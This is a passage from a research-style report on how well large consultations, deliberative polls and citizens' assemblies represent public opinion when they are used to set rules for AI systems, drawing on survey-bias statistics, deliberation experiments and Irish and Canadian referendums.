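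Suppose 8,000 people volunteer in a town of 75,000, roughly the scale of a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The town is evenly split on a rule, and the correlation ρ between supporting the rule and taking part is 0.05, which most researchers would call very weak. Then f, the share of the town that takes part, is 0.107, and the error is 0.05 × 2.89 × 0.5, or about 7 percentage points. About 4,580 supporters take part (12.2% of them) and 3,420 opponents (9.1%), so the consultation finds 57% support. The usual margin of error for 8,000 people is about one point, so a reader relying on it would wrongly conclude that a clear majority backs the rule.

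The effective sample size is the size of a simple random sample that would be as accurate on average. Meng shows that it is approximately

f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

which here is 0.119 × 400, or about 48 people. If turnout doubled to 16,000 and ρ stayed the same, the effective sample size would rise to about 108. Halving ρ at the original turnout would raise it to about 191.

In larger populations, much smaller correlations reduce accuracy as much. From a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated the correlation, ρ, at about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

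Participation rates are easier to picture than correlations this small. In the town, supporters were about a third more likely than opponents to take part. If the same were true of 1,000 volunteers from an evenly split country of 300 million, the result would again overstate support by about 7 points, although ρ would be below 0.0003. The error would be just as large with a million volunteers. An AI developer that opens a consultation to more users gains almost nothing in accuracy unless it also changes which users respond.

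Nobody can calculate ρ from the sample alone, because it contains no one who stayed out. Meng could estimate it for the election because the votes had been counted, but there is no such count of how people want a chatbot to behave. Enthusiasm for AI is one likely source of correlation. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) describes polls in which Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. Screening participants for familiarity with AI, as Anthropic did, could also shift a sample towards people who are positive about it.

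### Large surveys that overstated vaccination

COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to measure ρ, because health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official figures for the share of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Usual number of responses | How it reached people | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
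|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text messages and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Panel recruited by post | 4.2 points |

In April, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size of less than 10 for this question. By May, the Household Pulse's effective sample size was more than 99% smaller than its nominal size. The Axios-Ipsos margins of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph and almost never included the official figure.

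The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against vaccination figures and found a median error of 9.8 points. Of the 29 surveys with a statistically significant error, 24 overestimated vaccination. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the international version of the Facebook survey, which had about 25,000 responses at a time, with another survey that had about 2,700. The larger survey overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, and the smaller one by 14.

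In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two of the Facebook survey's designers, accept that it overestimated vaccination in the United States, but say they built it to detect changes over time and differences between places. A bias that stays about the same everywhere does little harm to such comparisons. A random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by that summer. Reinhart and Tibshirani also object that Meng's formula attributes all error to who took part, when some respondents may have misreported whether they were vaccinated.

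Their defence could apply to value elicitation, since a developer may only need to know which of two rules is more popular. But it holds only if self-selection changes the measured support for both rules by about the same amount. If volunteers like AI more than the public does, their support for "The assistant should act without asking permission" might be 20 points higher than the public's, while their support for "The assistant should be polite" is the same. The order of the two rules could then be wrong, as well as the levels of support.

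### Participation as exercises grow

The deliberative processes the OECD studied lasted 3.7 full meeting days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks. Cambridge offered each of its 40 members $1,000 for four days, or $40,000 in total. Offering 4,000 people the same terms would cost $4 million in payments alone. Dividing the $40,000 among them would give each person $10. Dai notes that typical academic studies pay up to $10 an hour, so at that top rate the money would buy one hour of each person's time instead of four full days.

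In large online exercises, people also choose how much to contribute. If 100 enthusiasts in a Polis consultation each vote on 200 statements and 900 other people each vote on 10, the enthusiasts are 10% of participants but cast 69% of the votes. They also cast about 69% of the votes on a typical statement if the software shows statements at random. An average such as Anthropic's 34 votes per person does not measure how evenly the votes were spread across participants. People who write statements have additional influence because participants can vote only on statements that someone has proposed.

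Some people who agree to take part don't turn up or don't finish. The G1000 planned for 1,000 participants and had 704. This is further self-selection, and it can happen after the organisers have balanced the panel. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* describes a way to protect the quotas against expected withdrawals, but the mix of attitudes that the quotas don't cover can still shift if the least interested people leave first.

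Letting everyone take part does not solve the problem of self-selection. In three Swiss municipalities that Kübler and Rochat studied, every citizen aged 16 or over may attend the communal assembly, speak and vote on binding decisions. About 4% to 5% attend. That is close to the response rate for a citizens' assembly, but the communal assemblies lack the second lottery that a citizens' assembly uses to balance its membership.

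### How far weighting and payment help

Weighting gives more influence to respondents from under-represented groups. It works to the extent that respondents think like the non-respondents in their group. In March 2021, people with no education beyond high school were 14% of the Household Pulse's raw sample and 39% of American adults. The survey weighted their share to exactly 39% and also weighted by age, sex, race and state, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points in May. The Facebook survey did not weight by education or race, and Bradley and colleagues conclude that this explains only part of its error.

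The Axios-Ipsos survey needed little weighting because its raw sample was already close to the population. Its organisers recruited panel members from postal addresses and gave internet access and tablets to those who had none at home. Bradley and colleagues think this recruitment contributed more to the survey's accuracy than later adjustment did. Assemblies that choose their members by quota from a pool of volunteers are closer to the Household Pulse, because they correct the sample after people have selected themselves.

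Payment can affect people's decision to take part. Kübler and Rochat cite an American experiment in which people were more willing to join a hypothetical session if it paid $25. The experiment measured only what people said they would do, and it doesn't show that payment attracts the people an assembly would otherwise miss. Dai reports that researchers at a 2026 workshop could not tell how low pay on recruitment platforms affects who takes part in AI studies.

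Practical help has a mixed record. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, recommends removing barriers to participation, and CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes a European project that calls for childcare, transport and digital training. The three Belgian minipublics covered all costs, arranged childcare and collected people who could not travel alone, but did not pay participants. Their acceptance rates were still about 3%. Such help is useful to a parent who wants to attend, but it doesn't give someone who thinks the event is pointless a reason to come.

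A promise of influence might give people a reason to take part. The OECD names commitment by public decision-makers as a key factor in high response rates, and several of the people Jacquet interviewed had declined because they expected the process to have no effect. Yet the Swiss assemblies make law and attract about one citizen in twenty. In Kübler and Rochat's experiment, features that emphasised the social side of the assembly as a community occasion raised people's stated willingness to attend, especially among the disengaged.

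Since none of these remedies removes the bias reliably, a developer can check whether a result would hold under a given amount of bias. If supporters of a rule are r times as likely to take part as opponents, and a share s of participants supports it, true support is s/(s + r(1 − s)). Suppose r is 2, for example because 4% of supporters accept an invitation and 2% of opponents do. A rule with 60% support among participants then has only 43% in the population, one with 86% has 75%, and one with 96% has 92%. An r of 2 is plausible. The Facebook survey overestimated the share of people vaccinated by 17 points in May 2021. In a population that was half vaccinated, an error of that size would mean that vaccinated people were about twice as likely to respond, assuming all respondents answered truthfully.

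## Experiments on discussion: does a group drift from the public, and do separate groups agree?

Even a perfectly recruited group may stop resembling the public once its members start talking. To measure this, researchers compare the participants with a control group that answers the same questionnaires but gets no briefing or discussion. Suppose the average rating of a rule rises by 1.5 points among participants and by 0.5 points among controls. The briefing and discussion then account for 1 point, and the other half point came from the news or something else that reached both groups. Statisticians call this a difference in differences.

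### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares them with 844 controls. The research organisation NORC recruited both groups from its nationally representative panel. The participants followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, in moderated groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the weekend.

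The paper focuses on 26 proposals that most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides on, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. Some of the changes were very large.

| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before they apply to live in the US | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
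| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

The control group's views hardly changed. Among participants, the two parties' average positions moved closer together on 22 of the 26 divisive proposals. On the 21 less divisive proposals, they moved significantly closer on only five. Fishkin and colleagues think partisans had formed their views on the divisive proposals without seriously considering the other side's arguments, and adjusted those views once they did.

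Participants became more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees on all five of the divisive immigration proposals, while several left-wing economic proposals lost support. Movement in both political directions makes a general slant in the briefing papers less likely, but the immigration papers could still have favoured one side and the economic papers the other. The control group took no part in the weekend, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the experts, the moderators or the other participants. Fishkin and colleagues note that earlier deliberative polls found little or no change among people who only received information, which suggests that discussion caused most of the change.

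### How long the changes lasted

Ten months later, most of the shift in opinion had disappeared. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Issue | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
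| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration and about 85% of the shift on the economy had disappeared. The small shift on health care mostly remained. Once Fishkin and colleagues accounted for changes in the control group, there seemed to be no lasting effect on policy views.

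They do not think this undermines a deliberative poll as a form of consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think while the issues are fresh and they have just weighed the competing arguments. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable answer when a government has one decision to make, but it is less reassuring for an AI developer, whose model may apply a rule for months or years after the participants have mostly returned to their earlier views.

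The groups differed more in voting. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, and controls by only 3.8. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and trusted their own opinions more. But even before the weekend, participants were better educated than controls, slightly less likely to be Republicans, and 0.33 points more liberal on the policy score. The researchers used data from the controls to predict participants' votes from their earlier views and traits. The predictions were accurate for most participants but underestimated Biden's support among those near the middle of the policy score. The earlier differences therefore probably explain only part of the gap in voting.

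### Like-minded groups

Discussion can also drive people apart. In 2007 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie published an experiment in which small groups from two Colorado cities discussed divisive issues, including climate change. The Boulder groups were mostly liberal and became more so, while the Colorado Springs groups were mostly conservative and became more conservative. Sunstein, a legal scholar, calls this the law of group polarization.

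He gives two reasons for it. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they compare themselves with the others and shift their views to fit in. Deliberative polls try to prevent both. Organisers assign people to small groups at random, give them arguments for and against each proposal, and train moderators to raise any arguments the group has missed. To reduce the pressure to conform, participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire and never vote by show of hands.

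The results from Dallas suggest that this package works, at least on issues that divide the public fairly evenly. They do not show which parts are necessary, because the organisers used them all together. Citizens' assemblies usually have balanced briefings and moderators too, but they end in a joint recommendation, so members may feel more pressure to agree.

Random assignment also protects less when most people already agree. If 85% of the public supports a rule, a random group of 13 will include two opponents on average, and about one group in eight will have none. Most of the arguments against the rule then have to come from the briefing papers and moderators. Many of the rules that AI projects adopt have about this much support.

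### Deliberative polls on AI

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held deliberative polls on how chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. In Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, 1,545 people met by video over a weekend, and 1,108 controls only answered the questionnaires. Software ran the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet members and moving the discussion through the agenda.

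Discussion changed few opinions. Participants' ratings moved significantly more or less than those of controls on seven of the 36 proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. In total, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Only two of the shifts were larger than one point on the ten-point scale, although with a few hundred people per group the study could easily have missed shifts of less than half a point.

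The largest shift was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.15 points relative to the controls. The largest shift in Germany was in support for chatbots taking their information mainly from the user's national organisations, which rose by 1.01 points relative to the controls. Participants' ratings of that proposal rose by only 0.48 points. The other 0.53 came from a fall in the ratings of the controls, who had no discussion.

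The controls were not a cross-section of the public either. The polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its volunteer panels, and 5,476 of them said they were interested in the event. It drew both participants and controls from those 5,476, so comparing the two groups can't show how interested people differ from everyone else. About 74% of the people assigned to the control group finished the study, compared with 39% of those invited to deliberate, which could also have made the two groups differ. In Germany, they already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Chang and colleagues say their weighted results generalise to the four countries' populations, but they weighted only on demographic traits such as age, gender and education.

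The lab has since held more polls on AI. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 on a Colorado law that regulates automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. It had 202 participants from across the United States, with 273 controls, and 52 from Colorado, with 67 controls. Even if the Coloradans were a random sample, the standard error for their group on an evenly split question would be about 7 percentage points, so only a large difference between the state and the country would be detectable.

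A month later, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to these uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before completing an action. Another poll, on wearable AI devices, had 319 participants in the United States (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026) and 261 in India (companion report, 2026). According to the lab's summary, both groups strongly supported giving users control over their data but differed on how much oversight they wanted from governments and other institutions.

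### Would another group reach the same result?

The cleanest way to test whether separate groups agree is to draw two random groups from one population, give them the same question, briefing and timetable, and compare their conclusions. Meta's 2023 polls come fairly close. Four groups considered the same proposals separately, but they came from different countries. Disagreement between them could reflect either chance or a real difference between the countries, so agreement is easier to interpret.

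The groups in the four countries largely agreed after the discussions, mainly because they had agreed beforehand. The average ratings in all four countries were on the same side of the midpoint for 29 of the 36 proposals before the discussions and for 30 afterward.

The changes in opinion were less consistent. For 22 proposals, ratings shifted significantly in at least one country, and for 16 of those, in only one. That count exaggerates the disagreement, since a shift can be significant in one country and narrowly miss the threshold in another. The direction of change, whatever its size, is a fairer measure, and it was somewhat repeatable. Relative to the controls, ratings moved the same way in all four countries on ten proposals, whereas chance would produce about four or five.

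The groups agreed most clearly on privacy. In every country, discussion lowered support for using past conversations without the user's knowledge and raised support for using them if users know and can delete their history. Both shifts were significant in Brazil, Spain and the United States. A developer could reasonably expect another group to move the same way on these two rules.

On two other proposals, opinion shifted significantly in opposite directions in different countries. Support for letting people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person fell in Brazil and rose in Germany, relative to the controls. Support for having chatbots present the views of international organisations, even where these conflict with national or local views, fell in Brazil and rose in Spain. A developer who had run the poll only in Brazil would have drawn the wrong conclusion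 about how discussion affects opinion elsewhere.

Another kind of repetition keeps the topic but changes the procedure. In an experiment that the Cosmos Institute describes in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, over 4,000 Americans discussed topics from earlier deliberative polls with one of six AI models, while a control group chatted with a model about travel. The shifts in opinion correlated with those in the original polls, which makes it less likely that the polls' results depended on who happened to take part. However, the models may have repeated arguments from the polls' briefing papers, so any slant in those arguments could have affected both sets of results.

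### AI as a facilitator

Moderators are expensive, so organisers who want thousands of people to deliberate are considering software instead. An early and well-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system shows the group the drafts with the highest predicted support, members criticise the winning draft in writing, and the first model revises it.

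Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and views within a group tended to converge. The members never spoke to one another, so the experiment tested mediation more than discussion. Agreement within each group doesn't show that different groups would settle on the same statement. The models that Tessler and colleagues used are now several generations old.

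*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested newer models in live conversation. Parisi, Thain and colleagues put 879 people into groups of three and had them divide real donations, worth $7,200 in total, among charities. In each of three rounds, participants proposed a split among three charities, chatted by text for five minutes and proposed a final split. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence over where the money went.

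The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 225 groups, gave each group one round with no facilitator, one with an AI model that summarised the discussion, and one with an AI model that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons. Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the median score after discussion was already 91 out of 100 in the first round.

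The facilitators did change where some of the money went. Compared with rounds that had no facilitator, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less in rounds with the facilitator that looked for problems, and 3.8 points less with the one that summarised. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this comparison and looked at nine charities, so some differences were likely to appear by chance. But these two were significant at the 0.001 level and would survive a correction for 18 comparisons. From the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the models repeated unusual proposals when they summed up, which gave those proposals extra weight.

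Participants did not seem to mind. They preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although people's shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. An organiser who checked only satisfaction and agreement would have missed the change in the result. A five-minute chat about charities is very different from a citizens' assembly, but the risk is likely to grow when a single model facilitates every group in a large consultation. Human moderators may lean in different directions, so some of their influence will cancel out, whereas a model that leans the same way in every group will shift the overall result however many groups take part.

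Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), who argue in *Position* that AI should help people deliberate in large numbers, acknowledge that language models often leave minority views out of their summaries. They want models to support human discussion without reaching conclusions for the participants. The charity experiment suggests that this is hard to do, since a summary alone changed the outcome.

### Lafont's objection and Fishkin's reply

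Lafont bases part of her case against deferring to minipublics on the kind of drift these experiments measure. Supporters of minipublics say that random selection makes the group representative of the public, and that deliberation weeds out poorly considered views. Lafont replies that deliberation also makes the group less representative, because after days of study the members are more like experts than ordinary citizens, and their majority may no longer match the majority outside.

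Fishkin accepts that the group changes, since the aim is to show what the public would think after hearing and weighing the arguments.

Lafont is right about the drift on some issues. By the end of the weekend in Dallas, 40% of the Republican participants wanted undocumented immigrants to go home before applying, while the control group's views had barely changed. On rules for chatbots, the drift was usually too small to detect, so a developer would rarely have to choose between the public's current views and the views people reach after discussion. But in the American group at the 2023 event, the share who had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT rose from 59.5% to 71.3%, apparently because the invitation had made people curious. Chang and colleagues also found that more participants in every country considered AI's impact positive after the event.

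Nobody can test Fishkin's claim directly, but it requires at least that the participants start out like the public. In Dallas, they began 0.33 points more liberal than the controls on the overall policy score, more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them. Changes in opposite directions on different issues partly cancelled out in that score, and the weekend had a much larger effect on immigration.

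The claim also requires that the result not depend much on how the organisers run the discussion. The consistent shifts on privacy in the 2023 polls suggest that it doesn't, but the charity experiment suggests that it does. If a change of facilitator can move money from one cause to another, "what the public would think" has no single answer, and an organiser can at most say what the public would think after a particular kind of discussion. The return of most opinions to their starting point does not refute Fishkin, but it means that a developer who trains a model on the results can say only that the public would endorse the rules after deliberating, not that the public, or even the participants, endorse them now.

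Better experiments would not resolve Lafont's deeper objection that people should not have to live under conclusions they have had no chance to examine, even if they would have reached the same ones. Organisers can partly address this by publishing the group's reasons and letting everyone else decide, as Ireland did when it held a referendum on abortion after a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law.

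## Votes and surveys held after citizens' assemblies

Ireland's abortion referendum is one of the few cases in which an assembly and a whole electorate have voted on the same issue. Most of the others were in Ireland or Canada.

| Proposal and year of the public vote | Support in the assembly | Support among voters |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland: allow same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62% |
| Ireland: lower the minimum age for presidential candidates to 21, 2015 | 50% | 27% |
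| Ireland: end the constitutional ban on abortion, 2018 | 86% | 66% |
| Ireland: remove blasphemy from the constitution, 2018 | 61% | 65% |
| Ireland: widen the definition of the family, 2024 | No vote on this wording | 32% |
| Ireland: replace the clause on women in the home, 2024 | No vote on this wording | 26% |
| British Columbia: new electoral system, 2005 | 95% | 58% |
| British Columbia: same system, second vote, 2009 | 95% (the same assembly vote) | 39% |
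| Ontario: new electoral system, 2007 | 92% | 37% |
| Yukon: ranked ballots, 2025 | Recommended | 56% |
| Victoria: merge with Saanich, 2026 | Recommended | 62% |
| Saanich: merge with Victoria, 2026 | Recommended | 32% |

The two proposals of 2015 and the one on blasphemy came from Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, which had 66 citizens chosen by lot and 33 politicians. The 86% for abortion comes from a survey of the assembly's members at the end of their discussions. For Yukon and for Victoria and Saanich, the table gives the assembly's recommendation but not the size of the majority behind it.

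Where percentages are available for both the assembly and the wider public, support was almost always lower among the public. The gap was 17 points on same-sex marriage and 56 points in British Columbia's second vote. The exception was the blasphemy question, where support was slightly higher among voters.

### The Irish assembly on abortion

The abortion case is the best documented, because researchers surveyed the members during the assembly. Farrell, Suiter and colleagues (2020), in *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*, followed the 99 citizens who discussed the constitutional ban over five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. The organisers did not let the researchers ask about abortion until the third weekend. On that Saturday morning, 62% of the members who answered disagreed with the statement that the constitutional position "should remain as it is". By the last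 Sunday, 86% disagreed.

Most of that rise came from undecided members making up their minds. Their number fell from 25 to 4, while the number who wanted to keep the ban fell from 8 to 5. Members without a university degree were more likely to change their views than graduates. Farrell and colleagues found no sign that people who knew little about the issue changed their views most, although they had expected this.

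They also commissioned a telephone poll of 1,029 adults in February and March 2017, and report 62% support for repealing the ban. That figure counts only the 389 people who were for repeal and the 235 who were against, leaving out the 405 who didn't know or wouldn't say. The members' starting support was also 62%, but that figure includes the undecided, so the two aren't directly comparable.

| | Assembly members, third weekend | National poll |
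|---|---|---|
| Against the ban, counting everyone | 62% | 38% |
| Against the ban, counting only people with a definite view | 87% | 62% |

On either basis, the members were about 25 points more liberal than the country. The poll also asked a different question, how people would vote in a referendum, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. By the final Sunday, 94% of the members with a definite view opposed the ban. In the referendum, 66% of voters did, so the gap had grown only from about 25 points to 28 since it was first measured.

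Two weekends of discussion had taken place by then, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it. On the first Saturday, the researchers asked members whether the constitution in general should change, a question closely related to views on abortion in the national poll. Only 5% of members disagreed, compared with 22% of the public, and members were much more likely to be undecided.

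Recruiters had gone door to door and filled all their quotas for sex, age, social class and region. They told people that abortion was on the agenda, while media coverage of the issue was growing quickly. They also turned away anyone who had campaigned on it or planned to. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives felt out of step with the public mood and so were more likely to decline. They suggest that future organisers ask people's opinions on the issue when selecting members, as Climate Assembly UK did.

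Overall, they are more favourable, concluding that the assembly and the public reached the same position. The two did agree on the basic question of whether to end the ban, but opinion polls had pointed to that answer before the assembly met. In an exit poll at the general election of February 2016, 46% of voters placed themselves between 7 and 10 on a scale where 10 meant abortion freely available to all women. Polls also predicted the referendum result much better than the assembly did. The 13 national polls held in the period up to the referendum put support for change at 65% on average, one point from the result.

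According to an April 2017 newspaper headline cited by Farrell and colleagues, 64% of the assembly wanted abortion without restriction. That figure is not directly comparable with the 66% yes vote in the referendum, which asked whether to remove the ban and let parliament legislate. Some people who voted yes wanted much tighter limits than the assembly had proposed.

If the assembly was meant to show considered opinion, its distance from the polls is not a flaw. Ireland debated abortion for another year after the assembly, and support among people with a definite view rose from 62% in the early poll to 66% in the vote, compared with 94% among the assembly's members. This suggests that a long public debate will not move the rest of the population as close to the assembly's view. But a referendum campaign gives people far less than five weekends of experts and discussion, so the result doesn't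 refute the claim that the assembly showed considered opinion.

### Voters in Canada

British Columbia held two referendums on the same recommendation from a citizens' assembly. *Citizens' Assemblies for Referendums and Constitutional Reforms* (Courant, 2021) describes how the province set up the first citizens' assembly in 2004 to propose a new electoral system. It had 158 members chosen by lot and two Indigenous members picked by hand. They voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several of them. In the first referendum, in 2005, 58% of voters supported the proposal, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%.

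Chance cannot explain the difference between 95% and 58%. If 58% of the province had favoured the system, the standard error for a random group of 153 people would have been 4 percentage points, and the assembly's result was more than nine standard errors above 58%. Either the people who joined were unusual, what they learned changed their minds, or both.

In 2009 the province held a second vote on the system, without a new assembly, and support fell to 39%. This time the government asked people to choose between the old system and the new one, instead of voting yes or no to a change, and gave public money to campaigns on both sides. The two results differ too much for the assembly's 95% support to have forecast both.

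Ontario copied the process, and its assembly voted 94 to 8 for a system that adds seats to bring each party's share of the legislature closer to its share of the vote. In the 2007 referendum, 37% of voters supported it. The gaps between assembly members and voters were much bigger in Canada than in Ireland, perhaps because few Canadian voters had any reason to study electoral systems for months as the members did, while nearly everyone in Ireland already had some opinion on marriage and abortion. Farrell and colleagues note that voters' knowledge played a part in the Canadian referendums too.

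A recent Canadian vote had a closer result. A 38-member assembly in Yukon recommended ranked ballots, according to Elections Yukon's *Plebiscite* (2025). Queen's University's *Electoral reform expert Jonathan Rose available for comment on Yukon plebiscite vote* (2025) reports that just over 56% of voters agreed in November 2025. The vote was not binding. Canadian Press' *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote* (2025) reports that the incoming premier stopped short of promising to act on it.

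The neighbouring cities of Victoria and Saanich held a joint assembly on whether they should merge. The City of Victoria's *Victoria-Saanich Citizens' Assembly* reports that the 48 members spent a total of 3,000 hours on the question over eight months. They recommended a merger in 2025. Both electorates voted on the same question on 17 October 2026. Daily Hive's *Victoria backs amalgamation, but Saanich voters reject becoming one larger city* (2026) reports official results of 62% in favour in Victoria and 32% in Saanich. Across both cities, 45% of the votes were for a merger.

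The same recommendation therefore matched the majority in one population but not in another. An organiser who checked the result only in Victoria would have judged the assembly representative. The members also lacked some information that voters may have cared about. The District of Saanich's *Saanich Council approves non-binding amalgamation question for 2026 General Local Election* notes that the assembly's report had no comprehensive analysis of what a merger would cost or how it could affect property taxes.

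### What Irish voters were asked in 2024

On 8 March 2024, Irish voters rejected two proposed changes to the constitution that originated in the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality of 2020–21. The assembly's members had never voted on the wording that the government put to the public, although people often describe the result as the public rejecting an assembly's proposals.

The assembly had recommended that constitutional protection of the family should not be limited to families based on marriage. The government's amendment extended the definition to "other durable relationships". The aim was much the same, but the phrase was new to the constitution and the courts would have had to decide which relationships it covered. Opponents made this uncertainty a major argument in the campaign, and the amendment won 32% of the vote.

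The change on care was larger. The constitution refers to a woman's "life within the home" and says the state should try to ensure that mothers don't have to take jobs for economic reasons. The assembly wanted to replace this with language that applied to both sexes and obliged the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community. In the government's version, the state would only "strive" to support care, and only the care that family members give one another. This gave people who wanted a real obligation, including some disability campaigners, a reason to vote no alongside people who wanted to keep the old clause, and only 26% voted yes.

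The assembly had also asked for an explicit guarantee of gender equality, which the government did not put to a vote at all.

No one can say how the original recommendations would have done. The family amendment stayed fairly close to the assembly's idea and still lost by more than two to one, so different wording might not have saved it. The care result is very weak evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's proposal, because people who agreed with the proposal could have voted either way. Turnout was only 44%, compared with 64% in the abortion referendum, and people who don't vote may hold different views from those who do.

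One of the apparent successes has the same problem. Most members of the Convention on the Constitution who discussed blasphemy preferred to replace the offence with a provision against inciting religious hatred. The government asked voters only whether to remove the offence, and 65% voted to remove it. The close match in the table is therefore partly a coincidence.

AI developers make changes of this kind when they turn people's votes or rankings into rules. If the public later rejected such a rule, the reason could be the participants' views or the developers' rewriting, and researchers would have to test both versions to find out which.

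### Which proposals reach a vote

Politicians usually decide which recommendations go to a referendum, and they have an incentive to pick the popular ones. Suppose an assembly makes 20 proposals and the public supports 10 of them. If the government uses polls to choose the four most popular and puts only those to a vote, all four will pass. Judging by the referendums alone, the assembly will seem to match public opinion perfectly, even though the public supports only half of its proposals.

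In Ireland, according to Farrell and colleagues, the government took up abortion partly because polls showed strong support for reform and because it needed the backing of an independent member of parliament who had made the issue a condition of joining the coalition. Other Irish recommendations, such as fixed terms for parliament, led to no change. The Dutch government rejected its assembly's proposal for a new electoral system without holding a vote, and Courant does not count this as a defeat in a vote.

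A vote does not guarantee action either. In 2012 most Icelandic voters supported a draft constitution that began with a one-day forum of 950 people chosen by lot, but the next parliament blocked it. This case is not in the table because an elected council of 25 wrote the text, and the forum only identified the important topics.

No referendum followed the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, so polls are the only way to compare its proposals with public opinion. In June 2020, the polling company Odoxa found majority support for most of the measures it listed, but a large majority opposed lowering the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. President Emmanuel Macron set that proposal aside. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) cites a count in which the government rejected 53% of the convention's recommendations and weakened or changed another 37%, leaving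 10% intact. If France had later held referendums on the surviving measures, they would have left out the convention's least popular proposal.

Polls have a weakness too, because they describe a policy in a sentence or two, often without its costs or the other measures that the assembly's members designed to go with it. A referendum at least follows a campaign, but the campaign makes it a poor test of whether the assembly was representative to begin with. Farrell and colleagues report that Irish voters who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote for repeal. The assembly may have persuaded them, in which case some of the agreement between members and voters is a result of its work. Or people who follow such things may already have been more liberal.

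### Do people outside defer to an assembly?

Experiments can separate these explanations because researchers randomly choose who hears about an assembly. Jane Suiter and other researchers ran an early experiment around the 2018 blasphemy referendum. They mainly studied whether reading about an assembly's findings made people better informed and more understanding of the other side. They found some evidence that it did, though neither effect means that people came to agree with the assembly.

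Germann and colleagues tested acceptance more directly. In December 2020 and January 2021 they asked 1,309 Irish adults whether the state should pay everyone a basic income of €200 a week, and then described an imaginary political decision on it. The decision always went against the person's own view. One third of the participants read that no assembly had been involved. Another third read that an assembly had recommended what they wanted but had been overruled. The rest read that an assembly had recommended the opposite and that the decision had followed its recommendation. In each group, half were told that parliament had made the final decision and half that it had been made by referendum.

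The participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

| Compared with no assembly, or with a decision by parliament | Fairness | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly whose advice decision-makers followed | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| Assembly whose advice they overruled | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
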